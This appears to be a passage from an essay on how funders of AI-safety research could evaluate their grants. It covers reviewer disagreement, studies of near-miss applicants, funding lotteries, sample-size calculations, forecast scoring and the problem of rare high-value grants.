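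The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, found something similar in 2014 when they sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of them. More than half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. Stanford's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* attributes noise in its own first-round reviews to short deadlines, readers working outside their expertise, and differing interpretations of the scoring guide. None of this measures agreement among SFF's evaluators, who discuss applications before they finish scoring. SFF could measure it by saving the scores they give before the discussion.

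### Applicants just above and below the line

If reviewers can't rank similar proposals, applicants just above the funding line should resemble those just below it, and later differences between them are probably due to the money. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren used this idea in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (2011) and found that winning a standard NIH grant led to only about one extra paper over five years, an increase of 7%. Many of the unsuccessful applicants had found money elsewhere. An extra grant may achieve just as little in AI safety if another funder would have supported the work, but it may matter much more for a group with no other source of money.

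Early awards seem to have larger effects on careers. In *The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018), Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt found that scientists who narrowly won a Dutch early-career grant received more than twice as much research money over the next eight years as those who narrowly missed one, partly because those who missed out stopped applying. A safety funder that treats later grants as proof of its good judgement may therefore be seeing the effect of its own award.

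*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang, 2019) reports that young scientists who narrowly missed an NIH grant were more likely to disappear from the NIH system than those who narrowly won one, but those who stayed wrote highly cited papers more often than the winners. A funder that surveyed only the people still in the field might conclude that rejection had been good for them, so it also has to trace the people who left.

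### Funding by lottery

Some funders now draw lots among applications that pass a quality check. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has done so for its Explorer Grants since 2013. When researchers surveyed its applicants, 126 of 325 replied, and 63% of those thought a lottery was acceptable for these grants. Only 40% wanted one for other kinds of grant, and most said it hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications. Applicants who had won were keener on the method than those who had lost.

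The British Academy began a similar trial for its small grants in 2022 and reported a more varied group of applicants and winners. It compared them with earlier years, so other changes could explain some of the difference. Neither scheme has shown that a lottery leads to better research than a panel's choice. The main advantage of a lottery for an evaluator is that random selection makes the winners and losers comparable, provided somebody follows up both groups.

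A safety funder would have to screen applications more carefully than a medical funder before holding a lottery. It should exclude any project whose researchers might publish a dangerous attack, since that could do more harm than a dull medical project.

### How many grants a test needs

Suppose a funder wants to know whether a new way of choosing projects raises the share that produce something useful from 20% to 30%. It assigns applications at random to the old method or the new one, and counts successes among the grants that each method makes. The usual standards are a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of grants needed in each arm is roughly

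n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and 0.84 from the 80% one. Here this gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 290 grants in each arm and 580 in all. SFF made 88 in 2025.

| Success rates compared | Grants in each arm | Years at SFF's 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 290 | 6.6 |
| 20% and 40% | 79 | 1.8 |
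| 40% and 70% | 40 | 0.9 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 | about 53 |

If SFF ran the first test on one year's grants, with 44 in each arm, it would detect a real improvement only about 19% of the time, so finding no difference would be almost meaningless. Coefficient's two main funds for this work list 232 grants for 2025. Adding all of them would bring the total to 320, still far short of 580.

BlueDot, however, made about 1,250 grants in the first ten months of 2026. At that rate, it would make enough grants for the test in under five months. Its grants averaged about $7,300, so the result might not apply to a group asking for $3 million. The result could still help BlueDot, and the test would cost little. Funders can also test for effects they expect to be larger. If a grant raised the share of new researchers still in the field after two years from 40% to 70%, a funder would need only 40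 people with grants and 40 without to detect the difference.

### A review that a funder could run

A funder should begin by writing down forecasts when it makes its decisions. For the example group, an evaluator might give a 60% chance that a developer changes a model because of the group's tests within two years, and a 90% chance that at least eight of the ten staff stay in the field. The funder can later score each forecast by squaring its error, so lower scores are better. The 60% forecast would score (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, if the developer makes the change, and 0.6², or 0.36, if it doesn't.

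If 25% of projects succeed, an evaluator who gives every project a 25% chance has an average Brier score of 0.19 (lower is better). One who correctly gives half the projects a 50% chance and the rest no chance averages 0.125. The second evaluator can tell projects apart, which is what the funder is paying for. Evaluators should also forecast how some of the projects they reject would turn out if funded elsewhere.

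The funder then has to keep in touch with rejected applicants. It could ask permission on the application form and pay people $100 to answer a short survey one and three years later. The most useful applicants to follow are those it turned down for reasons unrelated to quality. In 2025, for instance, Astral Codex Ten rejected some good ideas because of complicated conflicts of interest or a lack of money. The funder should also ask who else paid for the work, since an applicant who got another grant is a poor example of what happens without one.

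A funder can draw lots among applications near the funding line. With 200 applications, it might fund the best 30, reject 130, and have money for 20 of the remaining 40. Drawing those 20 at random probably sacrifices little quality, since reviewers are bad at ranking close cases. Two such rounds would produce 40 winners and 40 losers, enough for the question about whether people stay in the field. Comparing 20% with 30% would take more than 14 rounds, so several funders should agree on definitions and combine their results. An applicant who loses one funder's draw should be free to apply to the others.

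Outsiders should grade the results without knowing who paid. The funder can remove names, acknowledgements and dates, and mix in work by applicants it rejected. Specialists will recognise some papers anyway, and secret work will need graders who sign confidentiality agreements. If two people each spent four hours on every project, grading all 88 of SFF's 2025 grants and 88 rejected projects would take about 1,400 hours. At the example group's costs, that would be about $215,000, or 0.6% of the money SFF recommended that year.

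Finally, the funder should publish its failures, including grants that did harm. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026), one of Lightcone Commons' evaluators, asked readers to name the most harmful grants made in 2022. He had to ask four years later, which suggests that nobody had kept a good public record. Naming a young researcher whose project failed could be cruel and might discourage others from taking risks. A funder can avoid most of this harm by publishing totals for each type of grant, along with its forecasts, and naming only large organisations.

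### When one grant in hundreds matters

Many grantmakers would object that this kind of review measures the wrong thing. *Our grantmaking process* compares the AI Risk Mitigation Fund to a venture capital firm that backs many start-ups and expects a few to make most of the profit. Even in a small retroactive round for forecasting projects, Manifold's *Austin's Scores* credited three projects with almost all the value, and the judge had at first been sceptical of two of those three.

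If one grant in 500 produces most of a funder's value, SFF would expect to make such a grant about once every six years at its 2025 rate. It would have a 41% chance of making none in five years. A method that doubled the odds of picking such a grant would still have a 17% chance of making none, so it would be hard to tell the two methods apart from five years of results. It's also possible that nobody would ever know if a grant had helped to prevent a catastrophe.

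The objection is right about the final outcome, but even a very rare success usually requires that someone finish the work, that other researchers be able to reproduce it, and that people who build or regulate AI use it. A funder can measure all of these. It can also record which grants are long shots when it makes them, so that it can't later excuse every failure as one. Venture investors eventually have to show their backers a return, and a grantmaker who borrows their reasoning should at least be able to list the successes that justified the other grants.

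These ordinary measures could still mislead a funder. If HHMI had judged its programme by how often its scientists' papers flopped, it would have concluded that NIH's stricter grants were better and missed the near-doubling of papers in the top 1%. A safety funder that cuts its failure rate should therefore check whether it has also stopped funding the strange projects that produced its best results.
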